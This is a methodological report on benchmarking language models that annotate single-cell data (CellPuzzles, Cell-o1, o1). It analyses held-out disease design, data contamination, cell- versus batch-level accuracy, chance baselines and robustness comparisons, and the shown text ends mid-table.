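Whether exposure to literature on the four held-out diseases spoils the test depends on the claim being tested. Human annotators read the literature too, and nobody would call that cheating. A user with lupus samples may prefer a model whose training text covered lupus. The exposure does matter if the four diseases stand in for one that nobody has yet described, because the model could not have trained on any literature about it.

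The risk of overlap is more direct for models pretrained on the cells themselves. TEDDY and CellxPert were both pretrained on CELLxGENE, the database behind CellPuzzles, so a tester who doesn't check for overlap could evaluate them on cells they were trained on. Even a condition described as "unseen" may not be new to the model. *StateXDiff* says in one passage that the test drugs were excluded when the model learned its drug representations, but says in an appendix that held-out drugs may appear in an outside collection of drug responses used for that same purpose.

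*EPIQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest available check on data published after a model's release, though on a different task. Its benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about epidemiology papers, normally with the paper supplied. Wei, Min and colleagues built a second set of questions from 96 articles published in March 2026, after the release of all but one of the 14 models tested. The models ranked similarly on the old and new questions, with rank correlations of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 for the three question types, where 1 means identical rankings.

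Wei and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that memorised articles do not drive the rankings. But a rank correlation cannot detect memorisation that helps every model equally. If all 14 models had lost 20 points on the new articles, the correlation would have been a perfect 1. The raw scores are more informative, and they show no general drop. Averaged over the models, accuracy went from 78% to 79% on factual recall and from 53% to 55% on multi-step inference, and stayed at 50% on reconstructing a paper's conclusions.

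The same check would suit CellPuzzles well. It would need a lupus study released after the model and, for comparison, an older one as similar as possible in tissue, technology and labels. A late release date doesn't guarantee that the data are new to the model, since the study may have appeared as a preprint a year earlier or reused older samples. The test set would also need replacing for the next generation of models, which may have been trained on it.

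A prompt can contain enough detail to identify a study. The CellPuzzles templates cover age, sex, ethnicity, tissue, disease, smoking history, tumour stage, time since treatment and certain mutations. A model trained on a paper about a handful of patients might match the prompt to one of them and repeat the cell types the researchers found. To check, a tester can replace the exact age with a decade, drop ethnicity and smoking history, and keep the tissue. If accuracy barely changes, the model was not relying on the removed details. A large fall is harder to interpret, because smoking and age also affect gene expression. Removing the tissue as well would make the result even less clear, since an expert would want to know it.

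Wei and colleagues also withheld the article or replaced it with the wrong one. On factual questions, average accuracy fell from 78% to 12% without the article, so the models needed the text. But on multi-step questions, GPT-5-mini got 50% right with the correct article, 48% with none and 45% with a wrong one. It was answering largely from the question, the options and what it already knew, though Wei and colleagues could not tell which of these explained the result.

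For CellPuzzles, an equivalent test that deleted the gene lists altogether would reveal almost nothing, because only the order of the cells would distinguish them. Even a model that had memorised the study would get one cell per batch right on average. A higher score would show only that the order contained clues to the answers.

Smaller changes are more useful. Swapping neighbouring genes in each list leaves the biology nearly intact but breaks an exact match with a memorised list, so accuracy should hardly change if the model is inferring the answer from the genes. Removing the well-known markers tests whether the model can answer without the most obvious evidence. If it still identifies the T cell without CD3D, CD3E and IL7R, it may be using weaker signals that an expert would accept, ruling out the other labels, or recalling the case. Shuffling the whole list keeps the genes but removes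 their ranking, so the change in accuracy shows how much the model depends on the order.

Fang and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on memorisation. They took 991 cells from 89 batches and showed them to the models one at a time instead of in batches, with the same candidate labels. Cell-o1's accuracy dropped from 69.5% to 50.2%, and o1's from 73.3% to 47.0%. A model that had memorised individual cells should also recognise them when they are shown alone, so much of the accuracy must come from comparing cells and ruling out labels. The experiment cannot exclude general familiarity with the source papers, which would help in both settings.

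### A procedure for choosing held-out conditions

1. **State the intended use.** Write down which levels will be new when somebody uses the model, for example "patients with an autoimmune disease absent from training, in blood, from a different hospital". The test should be new at those levels.

2. **Choose diseases that differ in how they are new.** Include at least one in a tissue the model knows and one in a tissue it doesn't. If possible, test the same disease in both kinds of tissue, so that the effect of the tissue does not hide inside the effect of the diagnosis.

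3. **Remove whole studies.** Take out every study that contains the disease, with its healthy donors and adjacent normal tissue. Search for broader, narrower and alternative names of the disease as well.

4. **Build the in-domain test from new donors.** Keep all of a donor's batches on one side, and check for people who appear in more than one study, since large atlases reuse older samples.

5. **Add a test on a new study of a familiar disease.** This separates two costs that a held-out disease normally combines:

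   cost of a new study = accuracy on new donors − accuracy on a new study of a familiar disease

   cost of a new disease = accuracy on a new study of a familiar disease − accuracy on the held-out disease

If the three scores are 80%, 72% and 70%, the change of study accounts for 8 of the 10 points lost. Accuracy gaps can be interpreted this way only if the tests are equally hard.

6. **Make every choice on the training data.** This covers gene selection, scaling, prompt wording and the decision when to stop training. A tester who picks the best of several prompts by its score on the held-out disease has used up that disease as a test.

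7. **Measure the remaining overlap.** Report the share of test cells whose label occurs in training, and the share whose label occurs there in the same tissue. A test set where both figures are near 100% is asking whether the model can recognise familiar cells in an altered state.

8. **Check for earlier exposure.** Compare the dates of the data and the model, and include a study released after the model where one exists. Otherwise, rerun part of the test with blurred donor details and lightly reordered gene lists.

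9. **Fix the list before looking at any scores, and publish it.** Give the identifiers of the studies and donors on each side, so that others can look for overlaps that the tester missed.

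## What do cell-level and batch-level accuracy each measure?

CellPuzzles uses both cell-level accuracy, the share of individual cells labeled correctly, and batch-level accuracy, the share of batches in which every cell is labeled correctly. Models with similar cell-level accuracy can differ widely in batch-level accuracy. In the in-domain test, o1 and the direct-answer Llama model labeled almost the same share of cells correctly (64.8% and 64.1%), but the Llama model got far more batches entirely right.

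### The formulas

Batch-level accuracy has only one definition:

batch-level accuracy = batches with every cell labeled correctly / all batches

Cell-level accuracy has two. Yu and colleagues pool the cells of all batches:

pooled cell-level accuracy = correctly labeled cells / all cells

Fang and colleagues work out the share for each batch and then average the shares:

averaged cell-level accuracy = average over batches of (correct cells in the batch / cells in the batch)

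Pooling all the cells and averaging the accuracy of each batch give the same result when all batches are the same size. Suppose a model correctly labels all 8 cells in one batch and 5 of the 15 cells in another. Pooling gives 13/23, or 57%, while averaging gives 67%, because the small batch counts as much as the large one. Larger batches are usually harder, so pooling tends to give the lower figure. Yu and colleagues probably copied their in-domain scores for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o from the preprint, so their in-domain column may mix the two formulas.

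Fang and colleagues also report two supporting measures. Format validity is the share of answers that follow the required layout. Uniqueness measures how far an answer avoids repeating labels across cells. Both help to explain a low score, because they distinguish a model that recognises every cell but writes its answer in the wrong format from one that labels half the batch "T cell".

### What random guessing would score

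Suppose a model ignores the genes and assigns the N labels on the candidate list at random, using each once. There are N! ways to do this (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), and only one is entirely correct:

chance of a perfect batch = 1/N!

To find the chance for a single cell, fix its correct label and count the ways to arrange the rest, of which there are (N − 1)!:

chance for one cell = (N − 1)!/N! = 1/N

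A random assignment therefore gets N × 1/N = 1 cell right on average, whatever the size of the batch. With eight cells, it has about a 37% chance of getting none right and about a 37% chance of getting exactly one right.

| Cells in the batch | Chance per cell | Chance of a perfect batch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 1 in 40,320 |
| 11 | 9.1% | 1 in 39.9 million |
| 15 | 6.7% | 1 in 1.3 trillion |

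Luck alone almost never produces a perfect batch, so even a batch-level score of 3% is evidence of some ability. A low cell-level score, however, can come from guessing. Before any training on the task, Qwen3-4B labeled 10.6% of in-domain cells correctly, which is within the range for guessing. Cell2Sentence's 11.8% on lupus equals 100 correct cells in 100 batches. A model could match that by giving every cell in a batch the same label from the list, since each label is correct for exactly one cell.

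### Why errors come in groups

Because of the one-to-one rule, a valid answer to an eight-cell batch can get 6 or 8 cells right, but never 7. An answer with exactly two errors must have swapped the labels of two cells. One with exactly three errors must have mixed up the labels of three cells so that none has its own. A single error is possible only if the model breaks the rule, for example by using "B cell" twice and leaving out "plasma cell".

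This sets a minimum for batch-level accuracy. If every answer is valid, each failed batch contains at least two errors, so there can be at most half as many failed batches as errors. Yu and colleagues do not give the number of cells in each disease set, but most of their lupus percentages fit a total of 850, or 8.5 per batch. If that total is right, o1 mislabeled 153 lupus cells, so at most 76 of the 100 batches can have failed and at least 24 must have been perfect. The actual number of perfect batches was 37.

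### From cell accuracy to batch accuracy

A natural first guess is that a model with cell-level accuracy p gets each cell right or wrong independently, which gives

batch-level accuracy ≈ p^N

If o1's errors on lupus were independent, its batch-level accuracy would be about 19% (0.82 to the power 8.5). That is about half the observed 37% and below the floor of 24%, so the errors cannot have been independent if the answers were valid.

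A better baseline treats errors as swaps. Pair up the cells in a batch and suppose that the model swaps the labels within each pair with probability 1 − p, independently of the other pairs. A perfect batch then needs N/2 pairs to come out right instead of N cells:

batch-level accuracy ≈ p^(N/2)

The table compares Yu and colleagues' results with both baselines, which were calculated for this report. Every melanoma percentage that Yu and colleagues give is consistent with a total of 504 cells, or exactly eight for each of the 63 batches.

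| Model and disease | Cells right | Batches right if errors were independent | Batches right if swaps were independent | Batches right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, lupus | 82.0% | 19% | 43% | 37% |
| Cell-o1, lupus | 76.2% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| o1, melanoma | 77.4% | 13% | 36% | 13% |
| Cell-o1, melanoma | 88.5% | 38% | 61% | 60% |

Cell-o1's results are very close to the swap baseline on both diseases, so the one-to-one rule is enough to explain how much its errors cluster. The same goes for o1 on lupus, where 37% is high compared with 19% but slightly below 43%. Neither result requires some lupus batches to be much harder than others.

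But differences in difficulty between batches can have the same effect. If a model labels 95% of cells correctly in half of the eight-cell batches and 55% in the other half, with independent errors, its cell-level accuracy is 75%. The first formula then predicts that 10% of batches will be perfect, but about 34% would be, nearly all of them from the easier half.

The in-domain test provides better evidence for this. Even if every in-domain batch had the minimum eight cells, the swap baseline would have o1 label at most 18% of batches entirely correctly, and the direct-answer Llama model at most 17%. They got 19.0% and 29.7%. The Llama model's errors in particular must be concentrated in fewer batches than independent swaps would produce. Dividing the share of cells wrong by the share of batches failed gives the average share of cells a model mislabels in a failed batch. The Llama model fails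 fewer batches than o1, but it mislabels about 51% of the cells in those batches, compared with 43% for o1.

Disagreement among Qwen3-8B's eight answers to each batch is more direct evidence that some batches are much harder than others, at least for that model. Its cell-level accuracy was 89.9% on batches where all eight answers agreed and 46.4% on batches where they disagreed most.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues against making the same independence assumption about the tokens in a long answer. It says that a language model's errors are correlated and that a small share of key tokens, about 9% by one measurement, determines whether the answer succeeds. By analogy, a batch may contain six cells that any competent model recognises and two that determine whether the whole batch is correct, but the p^N formula assigns all eight the same chance of error.

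### o1's swapped pairs in melanoma

For o1 on melanoma, the first formula predicts 13%, which matches the observed figure only by coincidence. If errors were independent, about 19 of the 63 batches would contain exactly one error, but a valid answer can never have just one.

The counts suggest a different explanation, that o1 usually failed a batch by swapping one pair of labels. It labeled 390 of the 504 cells correctly and 8 of the 63 batches perfectly, leaving 114 errors in 55 failed batches, an average of 2.07 each. If o1's answers were valid, every failed batch had at least two errors, which accounts for 110 of the 114. The other four errors could fall in at most four batches, so at least 51 of the 55 failures were a single swapped pair, with the other six cells right. The two published accuracies can't confirm that the answers were valid.

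The swaps look like systematic errors rather than guesses. If o1 had narrowed each batch down to one uncertain pair and then picked at random, it would have been right about half the time. Instead, it was right in 8 batches and swapped a pair in at least 51. It may have misread a marker gene, or the researchers behind the data may have used a cell-type name in an unusual way.

Two other OpenAI models show nearly the same pattern. GPT-4o failed 53 melanoma batches, with an average of 2.26 errors per failed batch, and o3-mini failed 56, with an average of 2.39. Cell-o1, which had trained on thousands of batches labeled by the database's conventions, failed only 25.

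The simplest explanation is that o1 swapped the same two cell types every time. The batch size gives this some support. Every melanoma batch has exactly eight cells, the minimum, so the source data may have had only eight usable cell types. The same eight types would then appear in every batch, and confusing two of them would make nearly every batch wrong. Only o1's predictions for each batch can confirm or rule this out.

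If it did, that one confusion lowered the two measures by very different amounts. Correcting it would raise o1's cell-level accuracy from 77% to about 98% and its batch-level accuracy from 13% to at least 94%. Someone who saw only the 13% might conclude that o1 could not do the task on melanoma, when it had reversed a single distinction.

### What happens when the model sees one cell at a time

When Fang and colleagues showed the models the cells of 89 batches one at a time, both o1 and Cell-o1 labeled far fewer cells correctly. Cell-o1's batch-level accuracy fell from 33.7% to 1.1%, or from 30 perfectly labeled batches to one.

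Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models reason jointly about the cells in a batch. They may be right, but the experiment changed more than one thing. A model that sees one cell cannot compare it with the others. It also no longer has to use each label once, because the single-cell prompt drops that rule, and uniqueness fell as a result. Fang and colleagues also attribute some of the full batch's benefit to elimination.

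The drop in batch-level accuracy from 34% to 1% adds little to the case. These batches average 11 cells. If Cell-o1 had kept its 69.5% accuracy on single cells and lost only the rule that ties the labels together, it would have got only about 2% of batches entirely right, assuming independent errors. Losing the rule would by itself cause roughly this large a drop, even if the model had never learned anything from comparing cells.

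The fall in cell-level accuracy is more informative, because losing the rule does not automatically make a model worse at recognising a cell. Part of the fall could come from the unfamiliar prompt, since Cell-o1 had trained only on batches. But o1 had no such training and fell 26 points, compared with 19 for Cell-o1, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main cause. The remaining explanations are elimination and comparison, which the experiment cannot separate.

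### Separating elimination from comparison

A fairer control would apply the one-to-one rule to the single-cell condition too. The model would look at each cell alone and score every label on the list. A program with no knowledge of biology would then find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score.

Here is an invented example with three cells. The numbers are the probabilities that a model assigns to each label when its input is a single cell.

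| | CD4 T cell | CD8 T cell | NK cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 (really a CD4 T cell) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cell 2 (really a CD8 T cell) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cell 3 (really an NK cell) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

If the model takes the highest score in each row, it answers "CD4 T cell", "CD4 T cell" and "CD8 T cell". Only the first is right. If each label must be used once, there are six possible assignments, and the program multiplies the three scores in each. The correct assignment has the highest product, 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.128. The next highest, with the labels of cells 2 and 3 swapped, is 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.044. Accuracy rises from one cell in three to all three, although the model never compares one cell with another.

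The rule cannot correct errors when the model is confidently wrong. If the scores for cell 3 were 0.85 for "CD8 T cell" and 0.10 for "NK cell", the swapped assignment would score higher, at 0.068 versus 0.032, and two of the three labels would be wrong.

This technique already works in other fields. In *OTTER*, Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) adjusted the outputs of image and text classifiers, without retraining them, so that the predicted labels matched a given mix of labels. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.8% on image tasks and 15.9% on text tasks. They also proved that the adjusted predictions are the best possible if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for its training data and only the mix of labels has changed. A tester usually has to estimate that mix, but the CellPuzzles candidate list shows that it is exactly one cell of each type.

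The control would be easy to run on the same 991 cells. For an open model such as Cell-o1, the tester can read the probability of each label directly. For a closed model that returns only text, the tester can ask about each cell many times and count how often each label comes up. Standard methods can then find the best assignment of labels to cells without trying all the possibilities, which number almost 40 million for eleven cells.

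Cell-o1 scored 50.2% on single cells and 69.5% on batches, a difference of 19.3 points. If the control scored 64%, the list and its rule would account for 13.8 points of that difference, and something else, presumably comparison between cells, would account for the other 5.5. If the control stayed near 50%, the case for joint reasoning would be much stronger. Nobody appears to have run this control. The answer matters in practice because a laboratory with new samples rarely has a list of the correct cell types, and elimination helps much less without one.

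### Which measure to use

Cell-level accuracy suits a user who will check the labels, since it shows roughly how many need correcting. At 82% accuracy and an average of 8.5 cells per batch, an expert would find about 1.5 errors per batch. Batch-level accuracy suits a user who wants to accept a complete set of labels without checking it.

Neither measure can replace the other. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point about a word-unscrambling task, where a partial-credit score based on the number of edits needed to correct each answer correlated poorly with the share of words that were exactly right.

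In cell annotation, cell-level and batch-level accuracy can change by different amounts or even in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues tested this with scOPD's refinement step, in which the model reconsiders uncertain cells. On batches with a medium level of disagreement, the step raised Qwen3-8B's cell-level accuracy by only 0.29 points but its batch-level accuracy by 2.49. On the batches with the most disagreement, cell-level accuracy rose while batch-level accuracy fell by 0.27 points. This can happen if the step reduces the errors in one batch from five to two, which gains three correct cells but no correct batch, and swaps the labels of two cells in another batch that had been entirely correct.

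Batch-level accuracy is hard to interpret without the number of cells per batch. Under the swap baseline, a model that labels 82% of cells correctly would get 45% of eight-cell batches entirely right but only 25% of fourteen-cell batches. A reader who saw only those two percentages could easily conclude that the second test used a harder disease. Because a longer list offers more ways to go wrong, cell-level accuracy also depends on batch size, but less strongly. Batch-level accuracy is also more vulnerable to chance because it is based on far fewer results (63 batches for melanoma, compared with 504 cells).

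A tester should therefore publish both accuracies for each disease, along with the number of cells per batch, the share of answers that were valid and the share that had no repeated labels. But both measures count all errors equally, so swapping a CD4 and a CD8 T cell lowers either score as much as swapping a tumour cell and a fibroblast, which is a more damaging mistake. A table of which cell types the model mistook for which others would separate these errors and also show what went wrong with o1 on melanoma.

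## Why can a model score higher on unseen diseases than on familiar ones?

In the original results from Fang and colleagues, o1's batch-level accuracy rose from 19.0% on the in-domain test to an average of 28.2% on the four unseen diseases. Cell-o1's rose from 32.9% to 39.0%, so its accuracy gap was about −6 percentage points. Taken literally, this would mean that leaving a disease out of the training data helps a model label cells from that disease.

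It is much more likely that the batches from the four diseases are easier. The best evidence comes from models that weren't trained on CellPuzzles. None of the diseases is held out for those models, so they should score about the same on both tests if the tests are equally hard. But in the results from Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o's batch-level accuracy was 8.5% on the four diseases, compared with 2.8% on the other test. Before any training on the task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 12.7% on the four diseases, compared with 5.1% on the other test.

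The cell-level accuracy of GenePT, an older method, instead fell from 20.6% on familiar diseases to an average of 13.5% on unseen ones. GenePT labels a cell by finding the labeled cells most similar to it, and a method that depends so directly on known cells may gain little from an easier test.

### Batch size and label detail

The four disease sets seem to have small batches. The published percentages indicate the probable number of cells in each set, because each percentage should equal a whole number of cells divided by the total. For example, o1's 78.45% on colorectal cancer matches 1,871 out of 2,385 cells, and the same total fits the scores of o3-mini, GPT-4o and Cell-o1. The cell counts in this table are this report's inferences, and the accuracies are from Yu and colleagues.

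| Disease | Batches | Cells, inferred | Cells per batch, inferred | Cell-o1, batches right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 63 | 504 | 8.0 | 60.3% |
| Breast cancer | 125 | 1,062 | 8.5 | 44.0% |
| Lupus | 100 | 850 | 8.5 | 32.0% |
| Colorectal cancer | 251 | 2,385 | 9.5 | 28.7% |

The melanoma total is the most secure, since some models' figures don't fit the other three.

By comparison, the 89 in-domain batches in Fang and colleagues' single-cell experiment averaged 11.1 cells. The researchers also show that accuracy falls as batches grow. Batch size may explain why Cell-o1 did best on melanoma and worst on colorectal cancer, an order that the novelty of the tissues doesn't explain. Batch size can't be the only influence, because breast cancer and lupus have batches of about the same size, yet Cell-o1's scores on them differ by 12 points.

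The swap baseline from the previous section gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. A model that labels 65% of cells correctly would get about 9% of batches entirely right when batches average 11.1 cells, and about 16% when they average 8.6, as they do across the four diseases. This proportional rise is larger than o1's, even though the model's ability to recognise a cell hasn't changed.

But o1's cell-level accuracy also rose, from 64.8% to 79.8%. A shorter list of options can't explain that, because it raises the accuracy expected from guessing by less than three points. Coarser labels may explain part of the rise. A batch labeled "T cell", "B cell" and "monocyte" has fewer pairs that a model could confuse than one that separates naive from memory T cells. A batch of 15 types is also more likely to contain such close pairs than a batch of eight. Anyone with the released files could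 test this conjecture by comparing the labels in the two tests.

Changing the mix of cases in a test can change a model's score substantially, even if the model behaves the same way. *FailBench* (2026) gives an example from robotics. RoboFAC-7B, a model that judges whether a robot has completed its task, caught all 30 failures in a balanced test but recognised only 2 of the 30 successes, for a score of 53%. On the mix in the model's published test, which has 960 failures and 244 successes, the same accuracy on failures and successes would give a score of 81%.

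### Using o1 as a yardstick of difficulty

o1 was not fine-tuned on CellPuzzles, so its scores can serve as a rough measure of how hard each test is. If the four diseases are simply easier, o1 should gain as much as Cell-o1 does. In Fang and colleagues' figures, o1 gained 9.2 points and Cell-o1 gained 6.1, so Cell-o1's lead shrank from 13.9 points to 10.8. By this report's calculation, Cell-o1's apparent gain of 6 points becomes a loss of about 3 relative to o1. Compared with o1's rise of 9.2 points, the direct-answer Llama model changed by −1.4 points and the direct-answer Qwen model by −13.1, so both also did worse relative to o1.

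The result for Cell-o1 is fragile. Yu and colleagues report the same scores for o1, but lower in-domain scores and higher unseen-disease scores for Cell-o1. With their figures, Cell-o1's lead over o1 grows from 8.8 points in-domain to 13.1 on the unseen diseases, which would mean that it lost nothing on unseen diseases. That growth comes entirely from melanoma. When melanoma is excluded, the lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.5.

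o1 may also be an unreliable yardstick. Cell-o1 first learned by imitating o1's solutions, so the two models may do well on the same batches for reasons that don't apply to other models. Breast and colorectal cancer also have an enormous literature. If o1's training text included much of it, part of o1's rise reflects having learned more about these diseases than about others. The correction would then be too large and make Cell-o1 look worse than it is.

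The size of the correction also depends on whether the easier test is assumed to add points or multiply odds. Adding o1's 9.2-point gain to Cell-o1's in-domain score predicts 42.1% on the unseen diseases, 3.1 points above the actual 39.0%. But an easier test may not add the same number of points to every model. GPT-4o gained 5.6 points, although its score tripled. If the easier test instead multiplies every model's odds of a perfect batch by the same factor, that factor is about 1.67, because o1's odds went from 0.19/0.81 to 0.282/0.718. Multiplying Cell-o1's odds by 1.67 predicts 45.1%, which makes its shortfall 6.1 points, about twice as large.

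### Comparing a model with a trend

Researchers in image recognition dealt with a similar problem by comparing each model with many others. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many of the shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line when plotted on axes stretched to spread out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and on a second test set that other researchers had collected in the same way.

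The line did not follow the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. The ordinary accuracy gap therefore depends on how accurate a model is to begin with, and it is more informative to ask whether the model lies above or below the line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had already proposed this measure:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts from the model's score on familiar data

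The line comes from models that had no special robustness training. A training method with a positive value is not necessarily useful, because it could lift a model above the line and still leave it less accurate than before. The paper therefore adds relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data that the method causes.

The same calculation is possible for CellPuzzles, though with very few models. Five models in Yu and colleagues' results had no training on the task and solved at least one batch in both tests. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has to be left out because its in-domain score looks like a copying error. The other four are GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-9B, o3-mini and o1. On a log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), their points lie very close to this line:

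log-odds on the unseen diseases = 0.05 + 0.68 × log-odds in-domain

The table compares the trained models' batch-level accuracy with the line's predictions. The last column repeats the calculation without melanoma, using a line refitted to the other three diseases. Both lines were fitted for this report.

| Model | In-domain | Unseen, predicted | Unseen, observed | Difference in points | Difference without melanoma |
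|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-o1 | 27.8% | 35.3% | 41.3% | +6 | −11 |
| scOPD, Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 37.3% | 35.4% | −2 | −14 |
| scOPD, Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 37.9% | 47.8% | +10 | −10 |
| scOPD, Qwen3.5-9B | 35.9% | 41.4% | 40.0% | −1 | −18 |
| scOPD, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 42.5% | 36.4% | −6 | −21 |

When all four diseases are included, the trained models fall on both sides of the line, with no sign of a general loss. Fang and colleagues' scores for Cell-o1 put it almost exactly on the line. When melanoma is excluded, every trained model falls at least ten points below it. Training on the task may have taught these models things, such as naming habits, that help with familiar studies but only partly with new ones.

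Neither version of the line is reliable. The best of the four models used to fit it scored only 19% in-domain, so every prediction in the table extrapolates well beyond the data, and removing melanoma alone reverses the conclusion. The version without melanoma is arguably more trustworthy. Both o1 and o3-mini had their lowest batch-level scores on that disease, probably from one repeated confusion, and those scores pull the line down.

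Under some shifts, models' accuracies on familiar and new data do not fall along a line. Miller and colleagues' clearest exception is Camelyon17, in which models look for tumour in images of tissue slides and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The hospitals differed largely in how they stained and photographed their slides, which is much like a technical effect in single-cell data. A good in-domain score may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on another laboratory's cells.

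Recent work still uses these ideas, but more cautiously. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that if a line relates models' accuracy on the original data to their accuracy on shifted data, it can predict a model's accuracy on the shifted data. Researchers usually check for such a relationship by measuring how well the line fits. The paper also plots F1 scores, since accuracy can miss changes in the mix of classes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms for predicting accuracy on shifted data and found that they fail when subgroups of the data contain strong spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies a label but has no real connection to it. A laboratory's technical effects could easily create such correlations in single-cell data.

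*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a fake-news classifier whose F1 score was almost a perfect 1 on validation data from familiar topics but averaged 0.26 on new topics. With the best possible cut-off between real and fake, its F1 on the new topics would have been 0.80, so much of the drop came from a cut-off that no longer suited the data. A user would fix that problem differently than if the model had learned nothing useful.

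### Testing the same batches twice

A yardstick or a trend line can only estimate how hard the new data are. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, recommend avoiding this problem by keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. Their example is a model that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to pick out, and the model would do worse there even if it had been trained only on North American photographs. If we compared its European and North American scores, we would mistake the effect of denser wheat for an effect of the shift.

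The ideal comparison would be a second model trained entirely on the new kind of data, but there is rarely enough of it. Koh and colleagues instead replace part of the original training set with data of the new kind, keep the total about the same, and test both models on the same examples:

cost of the shift = accuracy when training includes the new kind of data − accuracy when it does not

RxRx1 is a set of microscope images in which a model has to identify the gene that researchers altered in the cells. Accuracy was 39.8% when the training data included images from the same experimental runs as the test, and 29.9% without them. The test was the same in both cases, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the 9.9-point difference.

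Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in accuracy, so their results don't show how common such drops are. They also describe shifts that caused no appreciable drop. In one, from biology, a model predicts where certain proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell. A small gap on a new disease is therefore not suspicious in itself. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists the plain difference between the two scores among the standard measures.

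For CellPuzzles, colorectal cancer is the best candidate for this design because it has the most batches. A tester could divide its patients into two halves, train on one half's batches instead of the same number of familiar ones, and test on the other half. Swapping the halves and training again would give a score for all 251 batches. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Cell-o1 got 28.7% of these batches right without training on the disease, compared with 27.8% in-domain. If the comparison model got 40%, accuracy would be about 11 points lower without training on the disease, whereas the ordinary comparison with the in-domain score shows a gain of about 1 point.

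The comparison score probably underestimates the attainable score, because the model must also fit the familiar diseases and trains on only about 125 batches of the new one. The problem would be worse for melanoma, which has about 31 batches in each half.

An ordinary cell classifier offers a simpler check. Open Problems' *All benchmarks*, a public set of tests for single-cell methods, includes one in which each method trains on some labeled samples and then labels the others. A tester could do the same within each held-out disease. If a simple classifier trained on some lupus patients correctly labels nearly every cell from the others, the lupus labels are easy to separate. If it does badly, a language model's low score on lupus may reflect ambiguous labels as much as the disease being new. The classifier's score helps show how clear the labels are, but the language model may be unable to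 match it because the classifier uses the full gene counts instead of a short ranked list.

### Matching the familiar batches

The tester can match batches without retraining the model. For each batch from an unseen disease, the tester picks in-domain batches with the same number of cells, the same tissue and equally detailed labels. If too few batches match exactly on size, the tester can calculate in-domain accuracy for each batch size and average them, weighting each size by how often it occurs in the disease set.

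Suppose half the lupus batches have eight cells and half have nine, and a model's in-domain accuracy is 45% on eight-cell batches and 37% on nine-cell batches. The fair baseline for lupus is then the average of the two, 41%, even if the model's accuracy on the whole in-domain test is only 28%. A lupus score of 32% would be a loss of 9 points against that baseline, even though it is 4 points above the overall in-domain score.

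The tester could also shrink the larger batches. Removing seven random cells and their labels from a 15-cell batch leaves a valid eight-cell batch. Label detail is harder to adjust, because merging "CD4 T cell" and "CD8 T cell" into "T cell" would put the same label on the list twice. The tester could instead keep both labels and count a swap between them as correct, for both the familiar and the unseen diseases. Tissue may be impossible to match for breast cancer and melanoma, since the collection lists neither breast nor skin.

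With ordinary text, a tester can match familiar and unfamiliar questions more closely by changing one feature of the same task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested ten such changes, such as a different currency format in a question about prices or a different prompt language. Accuracy fell every time, by 1 to 27 points. This method still doesn't fully separate novelty from difficulty, because some of the changes, such as adding typos or a distracting answer option, could make a question harder for anyone.

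### Rotating the held-out disease

If the same disease is always held out, its difficulty always contributes to the gap between the model's scores on unseen and familiar diseases. Testers can instead rotate which disease they hold out. For example, a tester could train one model without disease A and another without disease B, then test both on new patients with each disease.

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
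|---|---|---|
| Model trained without A | 50% | 35% |
| Model trained without B | 60% | 25% |

If the tester had trained only the model without A, the score would have been 15 points higher on the unseen disease than on the familiar one. With only the model without B, it would have been 35 points lower. Both figures are misleading because A is easier than B. Reading down each column shows that leaving either disease out of training lowers the score on it by 10 points. Subtracting each model's unseen score from its familiar score gives gaps of −15 and 35, which also average 10 because each disease is familiar once and unseen once, so the difference in difficulty cancels out.

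Holding out each disease in turn requires training a new model every time, which takes a lot of computation with the methods that Yu and colleagues use. Holding out groups of diseases requires fewer models. It also makes the test stricter if related diseases, such as the overlapping lung cancer categories, are held out together. The training sets should all be about the same size. Otherwise, removing a large group such as the lung cancers would mix the effect of an unseen disease with the effect of having less data. The tester also needs some unfamiliar data for choosing the model's settings. Koh and colleagues keep a separate shifted set for this, and in a rotation it could be another disease absent from both the training data and the test.

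## How many diseases and batches does a trustworthy comparison need?

A model can score differently on two equally hard tests by chance. If it solves 34 of 63 batches, it might have solved 28 or 40 of another 63 from the same source. The results tables from Fang and colleagues have no error bars, so readers have to estimate each score's uncertainty themselves. The counts, intervals and tests in this section are this report's calculations from published rates.

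### From percentages to counts

Multiplying the published rates of Fang and colleagues by the number of batches in each set gives the number of batches each model solved.

| Disease | Batches | Solved by Cell-o1 | Solved by o1 | Cell-o1's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 63 | 34 | 8 | +41.3 |
| Breast cancer | 125 | 42 | 40 | +1.6 |
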